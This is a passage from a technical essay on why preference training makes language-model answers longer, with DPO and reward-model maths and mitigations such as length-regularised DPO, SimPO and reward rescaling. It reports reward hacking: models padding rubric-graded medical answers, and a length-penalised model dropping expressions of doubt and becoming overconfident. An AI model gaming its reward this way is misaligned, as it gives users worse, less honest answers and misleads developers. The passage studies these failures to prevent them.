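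$$0.1 \times 200 \times 0.05 = 1.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 100 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

The gap of 0.5 implies that a judge would prefer the longer answer 62% of the time, although training has changed each token's log-probability by the same amount. For the two answers to score equally, each token of the shorter answer would have to become about 10% more likely. Averaging over tokens instead of summing gives the two answers equal scores. *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a recent model, gives this as the reason for choosing this version of DPO.

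It is less clear how this makes answers longer. Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with a longer chosen answer have inflated margins and contribute more to each update. A longer answer does contribute more tokens, but an inflated margin also makes the loss smaller, and DPO adjusts least on pairs with a small loss. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) examined 1,000 random pairs during training and found a larger loss, and therefore a smaller margin, when the chosen answer was the longer one, so training concentrated on those pairs.

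Both patterns are mathematically possible. If training has made every token about 5% less likely, the two scores in the example become −1.0 and −0.5, with the longer answer scoring lower. The loss is then 0.97 if the judge chose the longer answer, compared with only 0.47 if the judge chose the shorter one. In either case, length affects the loss for reasons unrelated to the judge's choice.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues supports this more general claim. They used two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked model answers. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. A model trained with DPO on the first set averaged 51.0 on five standard benchmarks, while one trained on the second averaged 40.6. When they changed the formula to count the same number of tokens from each answer, the second score rose to 49.7. The pairs were the same,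 so the sum over tokens had caused most of the drop. However, the experiment measured benchmark scores, not the length of the models' answers.

Evidence on length itself is mixed. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of choices by 227 people, to compare length with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. People favoured the two about equally, with log-odds of winning of 0.99 for an answer at least 1.5 times as long as its rival and 0.98 for an answer with Markdown. DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, but the share with Markdown, adjusted for length, rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The two preferences were similar in strength but had very different effects, as one would expect if DPO treats length specially.

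However, Ferrara and colleagues also tried the equal-token version of DPO from Lu and colleagues on the same data. If the sum over tokens were the main cause of the growth in length, this version should have reduced that growth. Instead, answers grew to 421 tokens in the small model, and in a larger one they were about as long as with ordinary DPO. Lu and colleagues had found that their version shortened answers from 372 to 339 tokens with a different model and dataset. The sum over tokens is probably one of several causes.

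Park and colleagues identify another cause. DPO's implied scores had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in scores on answers the trained model had written itself. Those answers were longer than nearly all of the answers in the data, so the model had not been trained on human choices between answers that long, and a scoring rule that is harmless at 80 tokens may be badly wrong at 200.

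### When the growth happens, and when it doesn't

Longer answers can be the first thing a model learns from preference training. In the HH-RLHF experiment, answers had become almost twice as long by the time training had covered a tenth of the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training made answers longer and moved the model further from its starting point, but did not raise the win rate. Park and colleagues suggest that the early rise in win rate came from GPT-4's own bias towards long answers.

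Repeated training can compound the effect. A DPO-trained model can produce new preference pairs by writing several answers to a prompt and using its implied scores to label the best and worst. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) found that the answers labelled best averaged 1,031 characters more than those labelled worst, so another round of DPO would start from far more skewed data than the first. The choice of judge also affects length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote about 200 characters more than one trained on labels based only on the size of the models that wrote the answers.

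Preference training hardly changes the length of some models' answers. Lu and colleagues trained two models on the same UltraFeedback data. Tulu2-13B had learned only by imitating good answers, and its answers grew from 262 to 372 tokens. Llama3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, and its answers went from 421 to 422 tokens. Lu and colleagues think the earlier training explains why Llama3's answers barely grew. In a smaller test by Park and colleagues, answers from Microsoft's Phi-2 grew from 252 to 276 tokens.

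In comparisons of personalisation methods, the generic model has usually had preference training too. Its answers may already be so long that fine-tuning on users' choices adds little length. But PRISM-X's fine-tuned models wrote more than its prompted chatbots, so developers have to measure the difference in each case.

### Rewards from rubrics

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to use a reward model trained on preference pairs. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "advises the user to see a doctor", and an LLM judge marks which of them an answer meets. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

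$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Nobody in this process chooses between a long and a short answer, so one might expect length bias to disappear. But imagine a rubric with five equal criteria, each requiring the answer to mention something. A short answer that covers three of them earns 0.6. Two more sentences can raise that to 1.0, and irrelevant sentences cost nothing.

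Many real rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria that asked for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training on medical questions, average answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, but made no progress on the others. For the same prompt at different stages of training, the correlation between answer length and the share of criteria met was 0.525 for presence criteria and almost exactly zero for the rest.

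These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause. They do show that the extra text did more harm than good. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three model families preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they had no rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by about 1.1 points, while conciseness fell by 2.9 and factual correctness by 0.85.

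*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the incentive more directly, before any training, by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, a change no larger than a harmless paraphrase might cause. A model trained on this reward wrote four times as much as before. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case.

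Length was only a symptom there, because cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness. How a rubric assigns credit still affects length. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared several reward designs for medical questions and got its shortest answers from one that subtracted credit for incorrect content. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing a length penalty made answers grow without limit, while an ordinary reward for the final result made them shrink almost to nothing.

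Rubrics don't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), average answer length fell from 683 tokens to 364 after rubric-based training, and to 425 when the rubrics were human-written. Anyone turning a user's profile into a rubric should still check the balance of criteria, since the person's interests and circumstances are mostly things to mention.

### Checking a training run

The simplest check is to plot average answer length against training step, using the same unseen prompts each time. The plot should include the model from before training and several versions saved during the first tenth of the data, because answers may stop getting longer after that. Counting how many answers reach the maximum permitted length also helps, since the limit can hide further growth. If the win rate rises only while answers are getting longer, the judge may be favouring longer answers.

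The next plot shows reward against length. It should use answers written by the trained model, because Park and colleagues found that a bias may not be visible in the original preference data. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend testing on a model's own outputs, since training acts on those answers.

The correlation between length and reward needs to be measured separately for each prompt, because some questions call for long answers and are also hard to answer well, which can hide a real link or create a false one. With a single version of the model, one can sample eight answers to each prompt, calculate the correlation for each set and average the results. With several versions, Mahmoud and colleagues take each prompt's average length and average score across all versions and subtract them from the individual values. This leaves only the changes in length and score for each prompt during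 training.

The last check compares answers from before and after training within length bins. After a DPO run, the implied score may carry the length bias, so a reward model that played no part in training is a better scorer. If too few bins contain both kinds of answer, an earlier checkpoint's answers will usually overlap more in length with the starting model's.

A result like WebGPT's 2% means that the reward hardly improved among answers of the same length. To find out whether the extra text is useful, someone has to read a sample of the longer answers and mark what the extra sentences add.

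## Limiting length during training

A developer can limit the growth in length through the preference pairs, the reward model, the DPO loss, or the reward during reinforcement learning. Longer answers are sometimes better, so each of these methods can remove useful information along with the bias.

### Balancing the preference pairs

The most obvious remedy is to balance the preference data by length. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the numbers matched. The longer answer was then the chosen one in only about half the pairs, whatever the difference in length.

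They also tried adding pairs instead of dropping them. In each new pair, the "chosen" answer was one that had lost its original comparison, and the "rejected" answer was a good answer to a different prompt. Length doesn't help to tell these apart, so the reward model has to learn to judge whether an answer fits its prompt.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens after RLHF | Win rate against standard RLHF |
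|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| WebGPT | Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack | Original | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Mismatched pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | Original | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
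| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Mismatched pairs added | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

Balancing worked well on Stack. The chat model's answers became shorter than before any preference training (203 tokens), and the panel of automatic annotators still preferred them to the much longer answers from standard RLHF. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack may contain other features that are easy to learn. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely more accurate than chance, and on RLCD it still strongly favoured longer answers.

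The losses on RLCD are harder to interpret than the win on Stack. On RLCD the model wrote 82 tokens instead of 94, and a panel that favours length would mark it down for that even if the content were just as good. The same bias would not explain the win on Stack, where the model wrote 148 tokens instead of 257.

Balancing also shrinks the dataset. If the longer answer won 57% of the pairs, a developer has to discard at least 14% of the whole dataset to make longer and shorter answers win equally often. In a personalised dataset, most of the discarded pairs would come from users who like long answers, so the model would have the least data left to learn those users' preferences.

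### Taking length out of the reward model's score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the data alone and gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the judges' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r^Q$ is the quality score, $r^L$ is the length score, and the other symbols are as before. A second term in the loss separates the two scores:

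$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho\big(r^Q(x,y),\,\mathrm{len}(y)\big)\big| - \rho\big(r^L(x,y),\,\mathrm{len}(y)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across the answers in a training batch. This term is smallest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third term keeps the weights behind the two scores at right angles to each other, so that they draw on different features of the answer. The developer then throws the length score away and uses only $r^Q$ to train the chat model.

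On OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, this cut the correlation between reward and length to −0.03. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although the chosen answer was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs. The length bias was smaller but still present. The new reward model scored the chosen answer higher in 82.4% of pairs where that answer was longer, and in 45.4% of pairs where it was shorter. The ordinary reward model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. Across all pairs, the ordinary model therefore scored the longer answer higher about 78% of the time, and the new one about 73%. One likely reason some bias remained is that a batch mixes answers to many prompts, while a preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt, so a score can have no correlation with length across a batch and still have one within pairs.

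Chen and colleagues also ran a small human study with eight college students. They compared chat models trained with the quality score against models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, choosing models with similar average answer lengths to reduce the effect of the raters' own length bias. Raters preferred the models trained with the quality score at all three lengths tested. The evidence is modest, since each comparison used 60 prompts and raters were told to consider brevity, but it suggests that the method improved more than length.

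A developer who already has a reward model can correct its scores without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of an unbiased score and a bonus that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b\big(\mathrm{len}(y)\big)$$

To estimate the bonus, they collect many scored answers and fit a smooth curve of reward against length. At each length, the method fits a straight line to the answers of similar length and gives the closest ones the most weight. The corrected score is the original score minus the height of the curve:

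$$\hat r^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat b\big(\mathrm{len}(y)\big)$$

A few hundred scored answers are enough to fit the curve, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The most successful version first subtracted a small fixed penalty per character and then fitted the curve. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, this version raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, although a few models got worse by about a point at most.

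Huang and colleagues then used the corrected scores to make training data. They took five answers from a chat model to each of about 60,000 prompts, labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and trained the model with DPO. Using corrected instead of uncorrected scores in this procedure raised the length-controlled win rate (an estimate of the win rate at equal length) by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9B.

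The method assumes that quality doesn't vary with length on average. Suppose reward rises by 0.45 for every 100 characters, with 0.25 due to bias and 0.20 due to useful content. The fitted curve includes the full 0.45, because nothing in the scores distinguishes the two parts. After the correction, an answer with 100 more characters of typically useful content gets no credit for them.

The correction can also reduce the overall correlation between reward and length while still leaving a length bias among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, then used each model to pick the best of many answers to a prompt. Across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most capable reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this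 new bias was larger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, the same four models favoured longer answers more strongly than before, and the answers picked by one reward model became 3.6 percentage points less accurate. The fitted curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, and only differences between answers matter when a model chooses what to write.

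### Changing the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the adjustment has to go into the loss. Park and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and subtract a penalty for every token:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The rest follows the derivation of ordinary DPO, with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$. The best model for this objective is

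$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels between the two answers as before, but the length term doesn't, because the answers differ in length. With $s_\theta$ as DPO's implied score, the loss becomes

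$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

The plus sign in front of $\alpha|y_w|$ weakens what the model learns from a pair with a long chosen answer, though it can seem to reward length. The size of the update from a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the whole expression inside $\sigma$, so a pair with a large $m$ changes the model little.

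At the start of training, both implied scores are zero, so ordinary DPO gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(0)=0.5$. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, a length term with $\alpha=0.01$ adds $0.01\times(200-100)=1$, which lowers the weight to $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. If the judge had chosen the 100-token answer instead, the term would be −1 and the weight would be about 0.73, or 2.7 times as large.

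In the earlier toy case, judges chose an answer with 100 extra characters 61% of the time, a log-odds of 0.45, which suggests a starting value for $\alpha$ of 0.0045 per character. The 61% of pairs that the longer answer won then each get a weight of 0.39, and the other 39% each get 0.61, so the pulls towards and away from length cancel. A larger $\alpha$ would train the model to write shorter answers than before, even though the judges preferred longer ones. This calculation counts the whole preference for length as bias. It also covers only answers like those in the data, so a developer still has to measure how long the trained model's answers are.

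In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty kept answers close to their original length. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the result slightly more often on HH-RLHF and slightly less often on the Reddit summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. A comparison at equal length is more informative. Ordinary DPO can also produce short answers if $\beta$ is large enough to keep the model close to its starting point. Models trained with the length penalty and a smaller $\beta$ wrote answers of the same average length, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on the summaries. They had moved further from the starting model without writing longer answers, so training had evidently changed something besides length.

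With the penalty, the win rate also rose steadily over two full passes through the data, rather than peaking within the first tenth. It finished higher than with ordinary DPO, and the answers were almost half as long. These results come from one model size and two public datasets.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the implied score itself. It becomes the average log-probability per token, and the starting model disappears from the formula:

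$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Because the score is an average over tokens, length alone no longer raises or lowers it, which removes one cause of length growth under DPO. However, SimPO does not penalise length, so if judges prefer longer answers, the model can still learn to make typical long answers more probable.

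Neither DPO nor SimPO lengthened the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which averaged 1,899 characters before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. Gemma-2-9B's answers, however, grew from 1,571 to 1,833 characters under SimPO. Meng and colleagues also compared SimPO with length-regularised DPO. For a Mistral model without earlier preference training, the length-controlled win rate was 15.1% with DPO, 17.4% with length-regularised DPO and 21.5% with SimPO. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the rates were 26.8%, 27.3% and 32.1%.

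SimPO does best here, but it differs from DPO in three ways at once, so the averaging may not explain all of the improvement. SimPO also lacks DPO's built-in check on drift. Meng and colleagues rely instead on small training steps, the robustness of language models, and preference data that cover many domains and tasks. One person's chat history is unlikely to be that varied.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

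In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract something from the reward when an answer is long. Singhal and colleagues used

$$R'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\Big)s$$

where $N$ is a maximum length and $s$ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards, which keeps the penalty in proportion to them. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed, in the sense that the reward stopped improving. On RLCD, the penalty reduced the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, and the resulting model won 44% of comparisons with standard RLHF.

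Their other changes to this stage also had drawbacks. Tripling the penalty on drift cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the model won only 45% of comparisons with standard RLHF. Rescaling the rewards in each batch gave 128-token answers and a 49% win rate on WebGPT, but only a 41% win rate on RLCD. In every successful run, answers were still longer than before RLHF. As with balancing, the panel's own preference for length may explain some of the losses.

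A fixed length penalty is hard to set because reward models use different scales. Huang and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.001 per character on many reward models. It changed none of the choices made by some models that strongly favoured length, and it made other models favour short answers.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, identify another weakness of adding or subtracting a length term: a model can earn more by writing less, whether or not the answer is any good. In their own tests, every strength of additive penalty they tried led to very short answers and a falling task reward. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the reward instead:

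$$\hat R(x,y_i) = R(x,y_i)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

The underlying training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the chat model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. $R(x,y_i)$ is the reward of answer $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell_i$ is its length and $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length. A hard question that needs long answers has a high average length, so a long answer to it loses no more reward than a short answer to an easy question.

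Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.33, which reduces the reward for a good answer of average length from 0.9 to about 0.68. Halving its length without loss of quality would raise this to 0.77, a gain of 0.10. For a poor answer with a reward of 0.2, the same cut adds only 0.02, so improving the answer can raise the reward more than shortening it. This no longer holds if all answers in a group have the same reward before the length adjustment, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group and length is then the only difference left. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum.

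They chose $\alpha$ in a short trial at the start of training. They took the largest value at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length would almost always still score at least as well as the group's average after rescaling. With $\alpha$ at 1, answers were much shorter but the model improved little.

The table gives their results for two chat models trained with a reward model on prompts from Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard-Auto is a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores responses to difficult user requests.

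| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | With rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | With rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

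Standard training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto. With rescaling, the length hardly changed and the score was 2.2 points higher. This is the best result of any method here, because it combines large gains on a chat benchmark with almost no growth in length. But some other surface feature may have changed in place of length, and benchmark scores and token counts would not detect that.

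A correction made before training can also stop working as the model's answers change. This happened when the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 reasoning model, which received some of its rewards from a language model that compared answers with a reference. MiniMax had trained this judge on outputs of varied length and on examples designed to expose its weaknesses, but the judge often still favoured longer answers during reinforcement learning. The company therefore tracked answer length throughout training and recalibrated the judge as soon as answers grew longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning.

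### When the correction goes too far

Some current reward models are biased against long answers, apparently because developers tried to remove the bias towards them. In the mathematics test from *One Bias After Another*, several newer reward models were less likely to pick a correct solution over an incorrect one when the correct solution was wordy. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words and the wordy correct ones 477, so these models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. They were trained on datasets that their developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity.

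A penalty on length would make such a reward model worse. The paper therefore tests a correction that works in both directions. It compares the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads an answer) for wordy and concise versions of correct solutions. The average difference between the two gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one, that represents wordiness. The correction removes this direction from the activations $h$ before the reward model calculates a score:

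$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This reduced the gap between wordy and concise solutions without making the reward models less accurate on concise ones. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to held-out AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models. The AlpacaEval test used a direction fitted on similar prompts, because one learned from mathematics doesn't necessarily suit open-ended chat.

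### When another bias takes over

Removing the reward for length doesn't stop a model from exploiting other flaws in its reward. Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when training pressure moves from the corrected feature to another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting.

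| Measure | Weakest penalty ($\lambda=0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened answers, but the model also became more confident and got many more TriviaQA questions wrong. The same training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, which suggests that the model had not simply lost its knowledge. There was no reliable change in how often it gave in to users' mistaken views.

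A plausible explanation is that expressions of doubt take up words, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models were 22.6% less accurate on average when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". A model that drops the phrase saves tokens and gains reward. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, and the experiment involved only one small model. It also used a plain additive penalty, so it doesn't show whether the multiplicative method of Li and colleagues, who used the same reward model, would have the same side effect.

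Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, with the same correction and test results, can produce real improvement in one starting model but replace one bias with another in a different starting model. The outcome depends on which answers the starting model is likely to write, which a fixed test set does not measure. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

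They advise optimising against the corrected reward, for example by choosing the best of many answers or doing a short training run, with at least two different starting models. The developer should then measure the resulting answers' correctness, length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. These measurements also matter when comparing personalisation methods. If a length penalty makes a fine-tuned model's answers as short as a prompted model's but more confident, judges may favour the fine-tuned model for its confidence instead.

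### Choosing a method for a small personalised dataset

None of these papers tests its method on fine-tuning a model for each user with only a few of that user's choices, so any recommendation for that setting is inferred from how the methods work.

Length-regularised DPO looks like the most practical choice. It uses every preference pair, keeps the starting model as a check on drift, and adds only one term to the loss. In P-DPO, a developer could add the same term to both the personal and generic versions of the loss. Balancing would discard scarce data, and SimPO would remove the check on drift, which matters more when data are scarce. The reward-model methods and Group Relative Reward Rescaling need a score for each new answer. Personalising that score would require a reward model that has learned each user's preferences from the same few choices.

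Setting a separate $\alpha$ for each user would be unwise. If someone picked the longer answer in 10 of 20 choices, the 95% confidence interval for their underlying rate runs from about 28% to 72%. A single $\alpha$ estimated from everyone's choices is much more stable and still allows for individual preferences. Suppose 100 extra characters raise one user's log-odds of choosing an answer by 0.80 and another's by 0.10. A shared $\alpha$ of 0.0045 per character subtracts 0.45 from both, leaving 0.35 and −0.35. This removes the average preference for length, but the personal parameters can still capture the first user's stronger preference for longer answers.

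Whether to remove the average preference for longer answers is partly a product decision. If fuller answers serve users better, a penalty that cancels the preference will make the chatbot worse for them. A developer can train several versions, including one with no penalty ($\alpha = 0$), and compare their answers to the same unseen prompts for length, accuracy and stated confidence. Comparison with the no-penalty version shows any harm the penalty does. Without that version, a poor result for personal fine-tuning could be due to either the personalisation or the penalty.

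## Deciding what to hold constant and designing the comparison

A developer who compares a personally fine-tuned model with a prompted one has to decide whether a difference in length counts as part of the result. That depends on the question:

- Which system do people prefer as delivered, at whatever length it writes?
- Which would they prefer if both systems' answers had the same length?
- Does a personal model suit its own user better than it suits other people?

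A company deciding which system to launch mainly needs to know which answers people prefer at the lengths the systems produce. A researcher who claims that training taught a model something besides writing longer answers needs to compare answers of equal length. Testing whether a model fits an individual requires a third comparison, between how well its answers suit that person and how well they suit other people. A model that writes longer answers for everyone might win the first comparison, tie the second, and suit its user no better than it suits a stranger.

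### Length as a mediator

Researchers usually hold constant things that the method under test doesn't affect. Length is different because the method affects it and it affects people's choices. That makes it a mediator, a variable through which a treatment produces part of its effect. Suppose that the log-odds of a person choosing system A's answer over system B's are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = q + b\,\Delta\ell$$

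where $P$ is the probability of choosing A, $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer A's answer is in hundreds of characters, $b$ is the person's preference for length, and $q$ is A's advantage from everything else. The comparison as delivered measures $q + b\,\Delta\ell$, the total effect of switching from B to A. The comparison at equal length measures $q$ alone.

Prompt difficulty can affect both length and choice, but the method doesn't cause it, so adjusting for difficulty gives a better estimate of the method's overall effect on choice. Adjusting for length estimates a different quantity, because it removes any part of that effect that passes through length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which introduced a length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval win rate, separates a model's direct effect on the judge's preference from indirect effects that pass through length. It estimates the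 direct effect by setting the difference in length to zero.

The choice of question can change the result a good deal, even with human judges. Hu and colleagues had people compare three kinds of GPT-4 answers with AlpacaEval's standard reference answers, and then with reference answers of similar length.

| What the prompt asked GPT-4 for | Human win rate against standard references | Human win rate against references of similar length |
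|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 66.7% | 58.9% |

In each case, matching the lengths moved the win rate about halfway to 50%. A company could fairly report that people chose the detailed answers 62% of the time, and a researcher that they did so 56% of the time at equal length. However, the matched references are different texts, so some of the change may come from their quality.

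Researchers who compare systems at equal length should also specify the length, because a personal model's advantage may depend on it. The model may have learned something about its user that it can use well in 350 characters but not in 150. Its advantage would then be larger when both systems write 350 characters. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats $q$ as constant, so researchers should state the range of lengths at which they compared the systems.

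### When length is a personal taste

The equal-length comparison can miss a real benefit of personalisation. Suppose Ana likes detail and Ben likes brevity. Each extra 100 characters raises Ana's log-odds of choosing an answer by 0.8 and lowers Ben's by 0.8. A generic model writes 300 characters for both. A personalised model that has learned only this difference in taste writes 400 characters for Ana and 200 for Ben.

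Both users choose the personal model's answer 69% of the time, although its answers are the same length on average as the generic model's. At equal length they would choose it 50% of the time. Personalisation would then appear to have achieved nothing, even though it had given each user what they wanted.

Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Whose Boat Does it Float?* They used a language model to infer a one-sentence persona from each preference pair, describing someone who would prefer one of the two answers. They then trained a smaller model to write answers for a given persona, and an LLM judge compared the results on overall quality and fit to the persona.

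In one set of tests, the researchers compared training techniques with a simple prompt containing examples. The techniques produced answers of quite different lengths, so the researchers compared only answers with the same number of sentences. The score combines quality and fit, and is zero for a draw and 100 for a system that wins every decided comparison. On questions from a safety dataset called BeaverTails, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the chosen answers, scored 27.8 points below the simple prompt without the length restriction, but only 9.0 points below with it. The DPO version with personas came out well ahead either way.

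The main personalisation test compared DPO with and without personas in the training data. Both models received the persona when they answered. Balepur and colleagues did not adjust for length in this test, even though answers averaged 5.4 sentences with persona training and 7.0 without it. They considered an adjustment inappropriate because a persona often relates to length, as in "The user is comprehensive".

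That decision is reasonable for personas that call for a certain amount of detail. Many don't, and for those a difference in length can sway the judge just as it could in the other tests. The decision probably did little harm here, because the model with persona training wrote less. A judge with the usual length bias would have marked it down for that, yet it won 45.8% of the comparisons on fit and lost 26.7%, with the rest tied. If it had written more, the same decision would have left the result in doubt. The paper could have addressed this by reporting the comparisons separately for personas that imply a length and those that don't.

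Like a shared length penalty in training, an analysis can separate general from individual preferences for length. Write each person's preference as $b_i = \bar b + u_i$, where $\bar b$ is the average across people and $u_i$ is how far person $i$ differs from it. The personal model's advantage in log-odds for that person is then

$$q_i + \bar b\,\Delta\ell_i + u_i\,\Delta\ell_i$$

The middle term is what someone with average taste would gain from the difference in length. The last term is the extra gain from suiting this person's taste. For Ana and Ben, the average preference is zero, so the whole advantage is in the last term. For a model that writes 100 characters more for everyone, the last term averages to zero across users. A researcher studying personalisation would want to remove the middle term and keep the last one.

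Doing this directly requires a good estimate of each person's taste, which a few choices can't provide. The middle term also isn't pure bias.

### How much people differ

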